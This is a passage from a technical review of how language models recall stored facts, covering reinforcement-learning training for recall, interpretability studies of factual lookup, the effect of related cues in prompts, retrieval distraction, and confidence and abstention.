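A simpler approach is to reward the final answer without prescribing the reasoning that leads to it. Ma and Hewitt first tested whether reasoning models already perform as well as they can on factual questions. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 points across four models and two collections of questions. The same prompt did not help the three open-weight models with mathematics, and Ma and Hewitt conclude that training on mathematics and code had not taught models to reason well about stored facts. But this contrast does not hold for GPT-5.2, the strongest of the four, which gained 1.2 points in mathematics and 0.7 on TriviaQA.

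They then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA by reinforcement learning. An exact answer earned a reward of 1, and a response that contained the answer among other words earned 0.5. The content of the reasoning trace did not affect the reward. The table shows accuracy before and after training. A second model extracted one answer from each response so that long lists of guesses would not count.

| Collection | Before | After |
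|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.1% |

The share of TriviaQA responses that exactly matched a listed answer rose much more, from 36.5% to 63.6%, because the model had also learned to give short answers in the expected form. The smaller gains on the other collections are better evidence of improved recall, because TriviaQA's training questions may resemble its test questions. The gain on SimpleQA was too small to be reliable.

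The reasoning traces offer little support for factual priming. On TriviaQA, their average length grew only from 94 to 107 tokens during training, and Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in their quality. In many cases where training had corrected an error, the model simply stated the answer earlier. Before training, when asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the model considered Rabindranath Tagore and then settled on "Abdul Hamid". After training, its entire trace was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling."

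In another example, the trained model was asked which country's largest hydroelectric plant is the Manuel M. Torres Dam. It suggested Mexico, Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before returning to Mexico, the correct answer. Some of this text may have helped it recall the right country, but it reads more like a series of guesses than a set of related facts. Ma and Hewitt, who were loosely inspired by spreading activation, say that getting models to reason that way remains an open problem.

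The training by Yang and colleagues used no reasoning. To examine which errors it corrected, they sampled 128 answers to each question from the original models. On Natural Questions, training corrected about 52% of errors when 9 to 16 of the samples were correct, and 6% to 13% when none were. Yang and colleagues take the corrections in the second group as a sign that some facts are stored but deeply suppressed. This is plausible, because a fact that a model states 0.5% of the time would be missing from all 128 samples about half the time, but better guessing could also contribute.

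Questions that the original model had never answered correctly were also the most useful for training. Training on them alone produced 83% of the gain from the full training set, compared with 31% for questions that the model usually got right. Yang and colleagues used the scoring rule described for VAKE, which helps explain the difference. The rule gives a high score to a rare success among many failures, but when nearly every attempt succeeds, the scores are almost the same and the model learns little from them.

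Some of the measured improvement may come from the grading. In a sample of 200 answers, the model that graded them agreed with human annotators 89% of the time before training and 95% afterwards. All its mistakes were rejections of answers the annotators accepted, so the drop in mistakes from 11% to 5% could account for about 6 points of the apparent gain. The average gain on the three collections where training worked was only about 10 points, although the 6-point estimate is rough because the sample was small.

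Learning the expected wording probably doesn't explain most of the rest of the gain. Rewarding only exact matches should have taught that wording most directly, but it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions by only 2 points, while rewarding any answer with the right meaning raised it by 16. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how rarely the models earned the stricter reward.

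Asking the original models to reason step by step also helped, but less consistently and by less than this training did. So training can improve recall much as reasoning and related facts do, without using either. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) examines what such training changes by comparing it with prompts that tell a model without the training how to search a hierarchy of knowledge but give it no facts. If the prompted model does as well as the trained one, it probably already stored the facts but had trouble finding them.

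None of these rewards depends on whether the text before the answer is true. In *RING* (2026), a method for adding large collections of documents to a model's weights, the model writes the title and content of the document it needs before it answers, and its reward depends partly on how long a stretch of each matches the original. The model cannot earn this part of the reward by guessing the answer. The method requires a known source document for each question, which researchers rarely have for facts that a model learned in its original training.

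## How a cue could reach a stored fact inside the network

A related sentence can change a model's answer only by changing the computations that produce it. Interpretability researchers study these computations and have worked out much of how models recall facts when asked directly. Their main experiments did not add such cues, so any account of how a cue works is an inference from those experiments.

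### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a stack of layers. Every token starts as a list of numbers, and each layer adds to that list, which is the token's hidden state. A layer has two parts:

- Attention copies information between tokens. It consists of many attention heads. Each head gives a weight to the current token and every earlier one, then adds a mixture of information from them in proportion to those weights. Later tokens contribute nothing.
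- The feed-forward part works on one token at a time and acts partly as a lookup table. When a hidden state represents "Marlow Street Library", for example, it may add information about that library.

The new hidden state is therefore the old one plus the outputs of these two parts. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Because the outputs are added together, researchers can estimate how much each part of the network raised or lowered the score of a particular answer.

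### Looking up a subject and extracting the answer

The standard account of factual recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model correctly continues with "Apple". They identified three steps:

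1. Early feed-forward layers add information about the subject to the hidden state of the last token in its name. For "Iron Man", the words that this state favours in GPT-2 include "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor".
2. Information about the relation, here ownership, moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in later layers use the relation to extract the matching answer from the subject's hidden state.

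Geva and colleagues tested these steps by disabling parts of the network. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Switching off early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 removed about 88% of the subject-related words among the top words decoded from the subject's hidden state, while switching off attention removed less than 30%.

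A model can look up a fact and still be far from stating it, because the third step, extraction, still has to pick out the answer. Just before that step, the correct answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words that the subject's hidden state favoured.

The experiment covered only correct answers, so it does not show where recall goes wrong. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a similar process in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They cite research by Yu and colleagues that traces false answers to two causes. Sometimes the early layers add too little information about the subject, which may mean the model never stored the fact. In other cases, the later layers fail to extract the right answer, which would be a recall failure if the information was there.

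*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward layers play a key role in storing facts in GPT-style models, but finds that Qwen-based models rely more on attention. An explanation of cues that depends on feed-forward lookups may therefore not apply to Qwen models, which showed some of the clearest gains in the awakening experiment.

### How contributions add up to an answer

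*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) examined recall in more detail, mainly in the model Pythia-2.8b. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads respond to the subject and raise the scores of words such as "Rome" and "Italy". Others respond to the relation and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject. Some heads do both, and the feed-forward layers also raise the scores of countries in general. "Italy" scores highest because both the subject and the relation raise its score, though few of the individual contributions would be enough on their own.

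Attention heads that respond to the subject can also add irrelevant facts. For example, one head raises the score of "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Wrong answers therefore routinely gain some score, and the correct answer has to outscore them.

Through this process, a small contribution from a cue could change the answer. In the invented example below, the first token of the library designer's name can only be "Edwin", "Ruth" or "Martin".

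| | Edwin | Ruth | Martin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution from "designed" | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Contribution from the library's name | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| **Score without the cue** | **4.0** | **3.6** | **2.4** |
| Probability without the cue | 53.4% | 35.8% | 10.8% |
| Contribution from the tram-depot sentence | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| **Score with the cue** | **4.2** | **4.6** | **2.6** |
| Probability with the cue | 37.1% | 55.4% | 7.5% |

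The cue adds 0.8 more to the logit for "Ruth" than to the logit for "Edwin", which multiplies the ratio of Ruth's probability to Edwin's by e^0.8, or about 2.2. Greedy decoding now selects "Ruth". If "Edwin" had led by 2 points instead of 0.4, the same cue would have left the answer unchanged.

The extra point for "Ruth" could have come from recall or from narrowing, and the final probabilities would be the same in both cases.

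Chughtai and colleagues developed a method that could help separate recall from narrowing. It divides each attention head's contribution according to the token that supplied the information. Extra support for "Ruth" from the library's name would suggest recall, and extra support from "1931" would suggest narrowing. But they warn that the method may mislead in longer prompts, because models move information between tokens. Information from the date could move to the library's name first and then appear to have come from the name.

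Their findings also offer a partial explanation of the reversal curse, because the lookup they found runs only from a name in the prompt to a fact about it. A cue could name another entity whose lookup leads to the answer, but it could not create the missing reverse lookup.

### Where a cue could act

A cue could change how the network looks up the subject. If the tram-depot sentence comes before the question, the hidden states of the "Marlow Street Library" tokens in the question can include information about 1931 and the depot. Later layers may then add more or different information about the library. A cue placed after the question cannot change the hidden states of the question's tokens, although it can still affect the answer.

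A cue could also give the model a second subject to look up. To answer when Tom Gores's team won the championship, a model first has to identify the Detroit Pistons. If it does so only in its later layers, the early layers that add facts about a subject will already have run. Naming the team in the prompt lets that lookup start in the first layer. This could explain why a bridging fact sometimes helps a model that already stores it.

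Finally, the model could use the cue directly at the last token to make every answer that fits it more likely (narrowing). Any added text also gives the model more computation, as experiments with filler text show.

Researchers could test these possibilities with activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. Ferrando and colleagues used it to copy states from prompts about entities whose facts the model could recall into prompts about entities whose facts it could not. Researchers could run the Marlow Street question with and without the tram-depot sentence, then copy only the hidden state at the library's name from the cued run into the uncued one. If the answer changed to "Ruth Calloway", the cue must have worked at least partly by changing how the model represented the library. The copied state might still carry the date, so they would need to repeat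 the test on facts the model could not have stored.

### Making an entity look familiar

A cue might also help by making the model recognise the library as something it knows about. Ferrando and colleagues studied how models recognise entities, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into a small number of active features. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

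Some features were active almost only for known entities, and others almost only for unknown ones. In the smaller Gemma model, a known-entity feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while an unknown-entity feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

When the researchers increased the unknown-entity feature, the smaller Gemma model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Increasing the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

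Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model examined in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the model declines to answer by default, and features that respond to known entities suppress that default. The model can then hallucinate if it recognises a name but lacks the fact in question.

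If the tram-depot sentence made the library seem familiar, a model that had replied "I don't know" might now give a name. Even if that name were correct, the sentence would have changed how readily the model answers. Yan and colleagues count any response without the listed answer as a failure, so some of their awakened answers may have started as refusals. Reporting refusals separately from wrong names would show how many did.

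A prompt can change whether a model answers without changing what it stores. An August 2025 update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that having a model role-play as a child increased the activity of an "I don't know" feature, even though the model had the answer stored.

Willingness to answer cannot explain why a model that had already answered "Edwin Hale" switches to "Ruth Calloway". Familiarity might still contribute, because Ferrando and colleagues found that increasing a known-entity feature made the heads that extract facts attend more to the entity's name. But more attention also strengthens wrong associations. In the example with invented scores, multiplying the contribution from the library's name by 1.5 would widen Edwin's lead from 0.4 to 0.6. Extra attention to the library's name would correct the answer only if the model's stored associations with the library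 favoured "Ruth" and something else in the prompt favoured "Edwin".

The researchers changed the features directly instead of adding related facts to the prompt, so it is unclear how much a cue would affect those features. One test would be to replace the true cue with a false one, such as "The Marlow Street Library opened in 1934 on the site of a brewery." The false cue should make the library look about as familiar as the true one does. If it also helped recall as much, the true cue's effect probably would not depend on the connection between the depot and the library.

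### Does the mathematics of attention predict awakening?

Yan and colleagues argue from the structure of transformers that a cue can awaken stored knowledge. In every layer, a token gives a positive attention weight to each earlier token, and its weights sum to 1. They therefore treat the weights as transition probabilities in a Markov chain, a process that moves at random from one state to another. Writing A⁽¹⁾ to A⁽ᴸ⁾ for the attention weights in the L layers, and H⁽⁰⁾ for the initial representation of the question and cue, they express the final representation as:

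H⁽ᴸ⁾ = A⁽ᴸ⁾ … A⁽²⁾ A⁽¹⁾ H⁽⁰⁾

Since the weights are positive, some path connects the cue to the position where the model writes its answer. The researchers conclude that the cue can activate stored knowledge along that path.

The same reasoning applies to every sentence in a prompt. "Copper melts at about 1,085°C" would also receive positive weights and have a path to the answer. A path lets a sentence affect the answer, but the effect could be negligible or harmful.

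The formula also leaves out the feed-forward layers and the matrices that transform the information attention copies. Geva and colleagues found factual associations in these parts of the network. The formula only repeatedly averages the numbers for the tokens in the prompt. It has no term for what the model has stored about the library, so averaging "library", "tram" and "depot" cannot introduce Ruth Calloway's name.

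The argument is meant to apply only when the model already stores the fact in the cue. Yan and colleagues express this condition as a requirement that H⁽⁰⁾ contain at least one nonzero number. Any ordinary text meets that requirement, including a newly invented fact that the model could not have stored.

Their appendix also infers that a helpful cue may exist, because one of the finitely many paths must have the highest probability. That premise is trivially true, but the most probable path need not lead to the correct answer, and a helpful cue could simply state the answer. The case for awakening therefore has to rest on the experiments.

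### When a neighbour's facts do not help

In *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could answer questions about one film using facts it had learned about a similar one. They used adapters, which are small sets of weight changes that researchers can add to a model or remove from it. For each of 150 films, they trained a separate adapter for Qwen3.5-2B on the film's facts and eight questions about it, and kept four other questions for testing.

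On a test of 30 films, the model answered 1.7% of questions correctly without an adapter and 30.0% with the film's own adapter. When the researchers instead used the adapter for another film that best matched the question, accuracy was 1.7%, the same as without an adapter. Choosing the adapter with the most similar weight changes gave the same result.

The matching method did find related films, including some by the same director. Pulici and colleagues offer two explanations for why the test showed no clear benefit, but their experiment cannot tell which is right. Similar films may have different answers to the questions, or each adapter may store its facts in a way that questions about another film do not activate. The researchers also caution that, with accuracy so close to zero, the test could easily have missed a small benefit.

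This result provides little evidence about whether a cue in a prompt can help a model recall a stored fact. Before training, the model got every test question wrong for 147 of the 150 films, so it probably stored few answers that a neighbour's adapter could help it recall. The result does suggest that learning about a similar film rarely makes the answer easy to guess.

The same adapters would allow a much better test of cues. Researchers could load a film's own adapter, add a related fact to the prompt as a cue, and measure how many of the remaining errors it corrects. They could then repeat the test without the adapter. The model would have trained on the answer with the adapter loaded, but almost certainly would not have stored it otherwise. If the cue helped more than filler text only when the adapter was loaded, that would be good evidence of recall.

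### A graph model of stored and supplied facts

*Prior Knowledge Makes It Possible* (Blum, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) analyses mathematically how stored facts combine with facts from outside. It represents knowledge as a graph whose points are entities and whose links are facts. A language model stores some of the true links and can request others by naming an entity, and it then receives one of that entity's true links at random. Answering a question means finding a chain of links between two entities. For example, "Alice likes pizza" and "Pizza is an Italian food" connect Alice to Italian food.

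Their main result is a threshold in how much the model has to store. It applies to graphs whose links are random and whose stored links are a random subset:

- If entities have fewer than one stored link on average, the stored facts form small, separate clusters. The number of requests needed to find a chain reliably then grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of entities. A graph with 100 times as many entities would need about ten times as many requests.
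- If the average number of stored links is above a sufficiently large constant, most entities belong to one giant cluster. The average number of requests then stays below a fixed limit, however large the graph.

The giant cluster helps because the model only has to connect each end of the question to it. If at least a third of every entity's true links lead into the cluster, the model needs at most three requests on average to connect each end, or six for both. It can then complete the chain from stored facts.

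The arrangement of stored facts matters as well as their number. Blum and colleagues describe two large clusters joined by a single link, where the model stores everything except that link. Finding the missing link takes a number of requests proportional to the number of entities. If a user put it in the prompt, the model would not need to search for it.

Real search systems do not return facts at random, and Blum and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may be too coarse to describe real trade-offs. A more important limitation for studying cues is that their model can always use every link it stores, so supplying a fact the model already has would change nothing. The theory therefore explains how a prompt can fill a gap in stored knowledge, but not how it could correct a recall failure.

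Assigning each stored link a probability of recall would make the difference measurable. If a question requires two stored facts and the model recalls each with an independent probability of 60%, it will answer correctly 36% of the time. Stating one of the facts in the prompt raises this to 60%, even if the chance of recalling the other does not change. A neighbouring fact that is not one of the two can help only by making them easier to recall. If it raised both probabilities to 70%, the model would answer correctly 49% of the time.

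## What partial context does to reliability and hallucination

Even if a neighbouring fact can help a model recall an answer, using one is harder outside an experiment. Researchers know the right answer and can use it to choose cues. When Yan and colleagues ranked triples without the full bridging fact, they still used its relation, which came from the known path to the answer. Someone who doesn't know the answer can add related text to the prompt, but can't tell whether it has corrected an error or made a right answer wrong.

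Suppose a model answers a share a of questions correctly without a cue. If the cue corrects a share r of the wrong answers and turns a share s of the correct answers wrong, accuracy changes by (1 − a)·r − a·s. For a model that is right 80% of the time, a cue that corrects 20% of wrong answers and turns 5% of correct answers wrong leaves accuracy unchanged, because the gain and the loss are both four percentage points. The awakening experiment could not measure the loss because it included only questions that the model had failed.

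### False facts in reasoning traces

The cues a model writes for itself while reasoning can be false. Gekhman and Herzig's team tested whether false facts in a reasoning trace are associated with wrong final answers. They generated 100 traces per question with Gemini-2.5 Flash and had the same model check each fact separately using web search. They discarded traces that contained no facts or facts the checker could not judge.

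| Collection | Final answer correct when all facts in the trace were true | Final answer correct when at least one was false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

The checker was told to label a fact incorrect if it found no evidence for it, so some of the "false" facts may have been true but obscure. The researchers checked ten "correct" and ten "incorrect" labels by hand and agreed with all of them, but these are small samples. If a quarter of the "incorrect" labels were wrong, a sample of ten would include none of the wrong ones about 6% of the time.

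Question difficulty could also explain the gap, because a model that has stored little about a subject will tend to get both the supporting facts and the answer wrong. To account for this, the team compared traces for the same question. They kept questions with at least ten traces containing false facts and ten containing only true ones, and dropped those that the model always or never answered correctly. They plotted each question's success rate with false facts against its success rate with only true ones. If false facts made no difference, the points should lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions, which the team takes as evidence that the model answers the same question correctly less often when the trace contains false facts.

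Random variation can also flatten a fitted line, because a success rate based on ten traces is imprecise, and imprecision in the horizontal measurement lowers the slope. If false facts had no effect, underlying success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every question had ten traces with only true facts, an ordinary fitted line would have an expected slope of (1/12) ÷ (1/12 + 1/60) = 0.83 instead of 1. With 50 such traces per question, it would be 0.96. Ten was the minimum number of traces, so noise probably explains only part of the result, but the average difference between the two success rates would be a safer measure.

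Even a clear gap within questions would not show that false facts cause wrong answers. A model that already favors Edwin Hale as its answer may write that Hale opened an office near Marlow Street in 1929, so the wrong answer would have led to the false fact. Longer traces are also more likely to contain an error. If each fact has an independent 95% chance of being true, a trace with five facts has a 77% chance of containing no errors, while one with twenty has a 36% chance. A model may write more when it is unsure, so long traces could contain more false facts and end in wrong answers more often without one causing the other. To test for a causal effect, researchers could replace one true fact in a trace with a plausible false one and have the model answer again.

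### Choosing traces by their facts

The team also simulated a system that samples many traces and answers only from those that meet a condition.

| Traces used | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All traces | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Traces that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Traces that state only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

On SimpleQA Verified, 2.3 of the 3.4 points gained came from leaving out traces that contained no facts. Checking the facts added only 1.1 points there and 1.4 on EntityQuestions.

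These figures also suggest how much question difficulty contributed to the original gap. Traces with only correct facts led to the right answer 41.4% of the time when every trace counted equally, but only 31.3% when every question counted equally. The first figure is higher because easier questions produce more such traces.

The simulation is limited as evidence about recall because its checker uses web search. A system that can look up every supporting fact can usually look up the answer as well, and one search for the answer would take less work than checking every fact in 100 traces. Gekhman and Herzig's team suggests rewarding correct intermediate facts during training, which would remove the need to check them each time someone asks a question. Even then, accurate supporting facts would not show that the answer is correct. After the strictest selection, the model was still wrong on more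 than two-thirds of SimpleQA Verified.

### When the entity is missing from the database

Yan and colleagues came closer to practical conditions in another experiment. They removed the entity named in each question from the knowledge graph, as if the database had no entry for it, and included questions that the model could already answer. Their method uses a language model to identify the entity and relation in a question, then searches for triples with a similar relation. It produces three kinds of cue:

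- The same relation for other entities. For the question about Tom Gores, this could be "Greenville Drive, owns, RB3 LLC".
- The question's entity with another entity's object, such as "Tom Gores, owns, RB3 LLC".
- The entity's type, which a language model infers from the question by choosing among 40 broad categories, such as "human" and "country".

The researchers compared these cues with triples that a standard retrieval method chose for their similarity to the whole question. The table gives the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B's first answers. Mintaka is a varied set of questions based on Wikidata.

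| Added to the prompt | Mintaka | 2WikiMultiHop | ComplexWebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.3% | 32.8% | 37.9% |
| Triples similar to the question | 25.9% | 38.4% | 31.3% |
| Same relation, other entities | 42.2% | 41.2% | 40.0% |
| Question's entity, another entity's object | 43.4% | 41.9% | 36.8% |
| Entity type | 53.9% | 42.7% | 38.6% |

On Mintaka, adding triples that resembled the question halved the model's accuracy, so at least about half of its correct answers must have become wrong. Only the entity type helped, raising accuracy by 2.6 points. A model had inferred that type from the question, so it contained no information from the graph.

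The second kind of cue is usually false, because it credits one entity with something that belongs to another. It lowered accuracy by 7.9 points on Mintaka but raised it by 9.1 points on 2WikiMultiHop. The gain is a problem for the recall explanation, because awakening is supposed to work by repeating a fact the model already stores, and a model should not store the false claim that Tom Gores owns RB3 LLC.

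A true fact about something else, a false fact about the right entity and the entity's type all raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points. These gains probably have a common cause, and the obvious candidate is again the instruction that came with the cues. The word "owns" may activate related facts even in a false sentence, but that would not explain the gain from the entity type, which does not mention the relation and raised accuracy on 2WikiMultiHop slightly more than the false sentence did.

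Results for Qwen2.5-32B and Llama3.1-70B show that it would be hard to choose a cue in advance. Adding the entity type raised accuracy on 2WikiMultiHop by 7.7 to 9.9 points in all three models. On the other two collections, it changed accuracy by between −3.1 and +2.6 points, with an average of −0.4. Yan and colleagues write that every model did best on Mintaka with the entity type, but they report 63.0% accuracy for the 70B model with it and 66.1% with nothing added.

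That model's best result on Mintaka, 71.9%, came from combining the first two kinds of cue. Each kind alone had lowered its accuracy, and adding the entity type to the pair reduced accuracy to 59.4%. Without a replication, this result only weakly supports using the combination.

### Right answers beside documents that do not contain them

Systems that retrieve documents often give the model only partial context. Joren and colleagues found that the context was insufficient for 55.4% of their questions from MuSiQue, even though that collection supplies its own passages. One example question is which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The context lists the film's actresses but not their television roles. A model that answers correctly has found the actresses in the text and recalled the television role from its weights.

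In *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) studied cases where a model answers correctly even though no retrieved document contains the answer, which they call "recall from parametric memory". They told models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to extract the answer from the documents, or to reply "NO-RES" if the documents did not contain it. The models often answered anyway, and some of those answers were right.

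Their published figures give a minimum for how often this happened. When the search system returned one document per TriviaQA question, that document contained the answer for 39.15% of questions, and the base version of Llama 2 7B answered 55.85% correctly. Even if the model answered every question correctly when the document contained the answer, at least 16.7 points of its accuracy, or about 30% of its correct answers, came from questions where it did not. Some of those documents may have implied the answer or given it under another name. But the model scored 55.57% with no documents, so it could clearly answer many of these questions from its weights.

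A correct answer of this kind can still mislead a user about its source. Suppose a search for the designer of the Marlow Street Library returns a page about the tram depot that once stood there. The model replies "Ruth Calloway", and the system displays a link to the page. The name is right, but the user believes the page supports it. If they cite the page, anyone who checks it will find no mention of Calloway. If the model had wrongly answered "Edwin Hale", the link would have made the page seem to support the error. The developer might also waste time correcting or replacing the page when the error came from the model's weights.

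Asking a model for a supporting quotation helps only if someone checks it. Cuconasu and colleagues told models to support each answer with a "Proof" from the documents, then counted how often the proof contained the answer. The highest rate was 68%, and they warn that the proof might not come from the documents. A program can detect an invented quotation by searching the documents for it, but deciding whether a real quotation supports the answer is harder.

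### Related passages as distractions

Research on retrieval usually treats partially relevant text as a source of errors. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the question "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" paired with a passage that gives the birth date of his eldest son, Robert, instead of his own. A model could copy that wrong date into its answer.

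They tell a model to answer from a passage, or to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer. For a passage p that does not contain the answer to question q, the distracting effect is:

DE = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

If the model has a 30% chance of declining, the score is 0.7. Passages that the search system ranked higher had higher scores on average, and so did the top results after a second program reordered them by relevance. A better search system finds more documents that contain the answer, but the irrelevant ones it ranks highly are more likely to mislead the model. Amiraz and colleagues also found that when the prompt included a passage with the right answer, passages with higher scores reduced accuracy more.

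The score does not separate distraction from recall. If the tram-depot sentence helped a model recall Ruth Calloway, the model would be less likely to decline to answer, and the sentence would score as more distracting. Amiraz and colleagues recognise that a model may answer from memory, but they expect this to affect all passages for a question similarly, so the ranking of those passages would remain valid. That assumption fails if some passages are better cues than others. Recording whether each answer was right would separate the two effects.

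In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) measured how much adding a document without the answer reduces accuracy. Llama 2 answered 56.5% of questions correctly when the prompt contained only the document with the answer. Adding one related document without the answer reduced this to 42.8%, while adding one random document reduced it to 48.8%. About six points of the loss depended on the document being related. This test used an old model with strict limits on its output, so the loss for current models could be quite different.

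They mainly set out to re-examine *The Power of Noise* (2024), which had reported that random documents could improve accuracy. They reproduced the benefit with the original settings, but it mostly disappeared with newer models and more realistic prompts. In the most extreme case, Llama 3 scored 14.6% with only the document that contained the answer and 68.7% with 12 random documents added. The low score was largely a formatting failure, because the model often wrote placeholder text instead of an answer. With a clearer instruction, the model's normal chat format and room for longer answers, it scored 87.0% without random documents and 85.4% with 12. A cue could raise accuracy in the same way if it happened to make the task clearer.

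### Confidence and abstention

A wrong answer does less harm if the model signals that it is unsure. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, asked four models with 7 to 8 billion weights to state their confidence when answering with retrieved passages. They sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. A model that always claims 90% confidence and is right half the time has an error of 0.4. All four models had average errors above 0.4.

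In a controlled test, two of the models first received only a passage that supported the right answer. Adding two related passages without the answer raised the models' stated confidence and made it a worse guide to which answers were right. The probability that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than an incorrect one fell by 4.6% for one model and 10.7% for the other. Adding irrelevant passages also raised confidence and reduced this probability by 8.6% and 15.7%. The test shows that text can make a model more confident without giving it better evidence. It does not show what happens when a model has only related text, because the right answer was in the prompt throughout.

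Higher confidence can turn a refusal into a hallucination. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0. The expected score from answering is p − 3(1 − p), where p is the probability of being right. This is positive only when p is above 75%, so a model that is right 70% of the time should abstain. If related text raises the model's stated confidence to 80% without making it more accurate, a system that relies on that number will answer and lose 0.2 points per question on average.

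*CalibraRL* (2026) also found that many wrong answers came with stated confidence above 0.8. To look for unnecessary refusals, it took questions to which a model sometimes replied "I don't know" and checked how often the model's other replies were correct. If they usually were, the refusal may have been unnecessary.

Simply telling a model to abstain often fails. Cuconasu and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 2 replied "NO-RES" only 30.2% of the time when its single document lacked the answer. Most models refused less often as the number of documents grew. In *EvidentialRAG* (2026), a study of conflicting sources, an ordinary retrieval system declined in only 8.4% of the cases where it should have, and only 15.2% of its refusals were appropriate. The paper's method raised these figures to 68.3% and 72.5%.

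A model that declined to answer whenever its context was insufficient would avoid many errors, but it would also withhold correct answers it can give from memory. Joren and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict errors from the answering model's confidence and a separate model's judgement of whether the context was sufficient. Their system declines when the predicted risk of error passes a chosen threshold. This improved the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%, although in some tests the sufficiency judgement added nothing. Training models on examples with the answer "I don't know" worked less well, and the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

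Researchers also disagree about how a model should behave when no passage contains the answer. Cuconasu and colleagues instructed their models to decline. Joren and colleagues would accept a correct answer that combines the text with stored knowledge. Liu and colleagues propose that the model should respond as it would without the unhelpful passages. A model that followed this rule perfectly would not be distracted by those passages, but it also could not use them as cues to recall stored facts. Declining is the safest choice for a system that promises answers from a particular set of documents. A general assistant could reasonably answer from memory if it clearly says so.

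### Using a cue without knowing the answer

A cue can still be useful for producing candidate answers that someone will check. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. A cue corrects 10 of the 40 errors, makes 6 of the 60 correct answers wrong, and replaces 15 wrong answers with different wrong ones. Accuracy rises to 64%. Of the 31 answers that changed, the new one is right in 10 cases, the old one in 6 and neither in 15, so a change is weak evidence about which answer to trust. But if the user keeps both answers to every question, the right one is among them for 70 questions, and the user can identify it by checking a source that states the answer.

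Developers can also use cues to diagnose a model's errors. They can test the model on questions whose answers they know, look for errors that a cue corrects more often than filler text or repeated attempts do, and then examine whether the model stored those facts. If a cue occasionally makes a correct answer wrong, it does no harm here because no user relies on the output.

A cued answer still needs verification, even if the cue is true and the model sounds certain. A system should not present the cue as the source of an answer that the cue does not contain. If users add their own hunch to a prompt, the model may simply complete their mistake, since models continue a wrong first token as readily as a right one. Trying several cues and accepting the most frequent answer is not an independent check. If a model's weights link the Marlow Street Library more strongly with Edwin Hale than with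 Ruth Calloway, it may name Hale every time, whether or not that is correct.

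## What a failure to answer shows about what a model knows

When a model gets a question wrong, people often conclude that it lacks the fact. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The answer really was wrong, and the question had one clear answer.
2. The model would usually fail this question and did not just fail it once by chance.
3. If the model stored the fact, this question would make the model recall it.
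4. If the model recalled the fact, it would say so.

Correct labels and repeated sampling can support the first two. Cue-dependent recall breaks the third.

A correct answer after a cue shows that a model already stored the fact only if the model did not copy the answer from the cue, infer it or guess it.

An invented example shows how far both inferences can mislead. Suppose a model stores half the facts in a test. It correctly answers 60% of direct questions about those facts and guesses the right answer to 5% of the others. It then stores the answers to 30% of the questions it fails. A cue corrects half of the failures on stored facts, but also lets the model guess the right answer to 20% of the failed questions about facts it does not store. Only 51% of the errors the cue corrects concern stored facts. If the cue had left the guessing rate at 5%, the share would be 81%.

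### Questions that leave out the name

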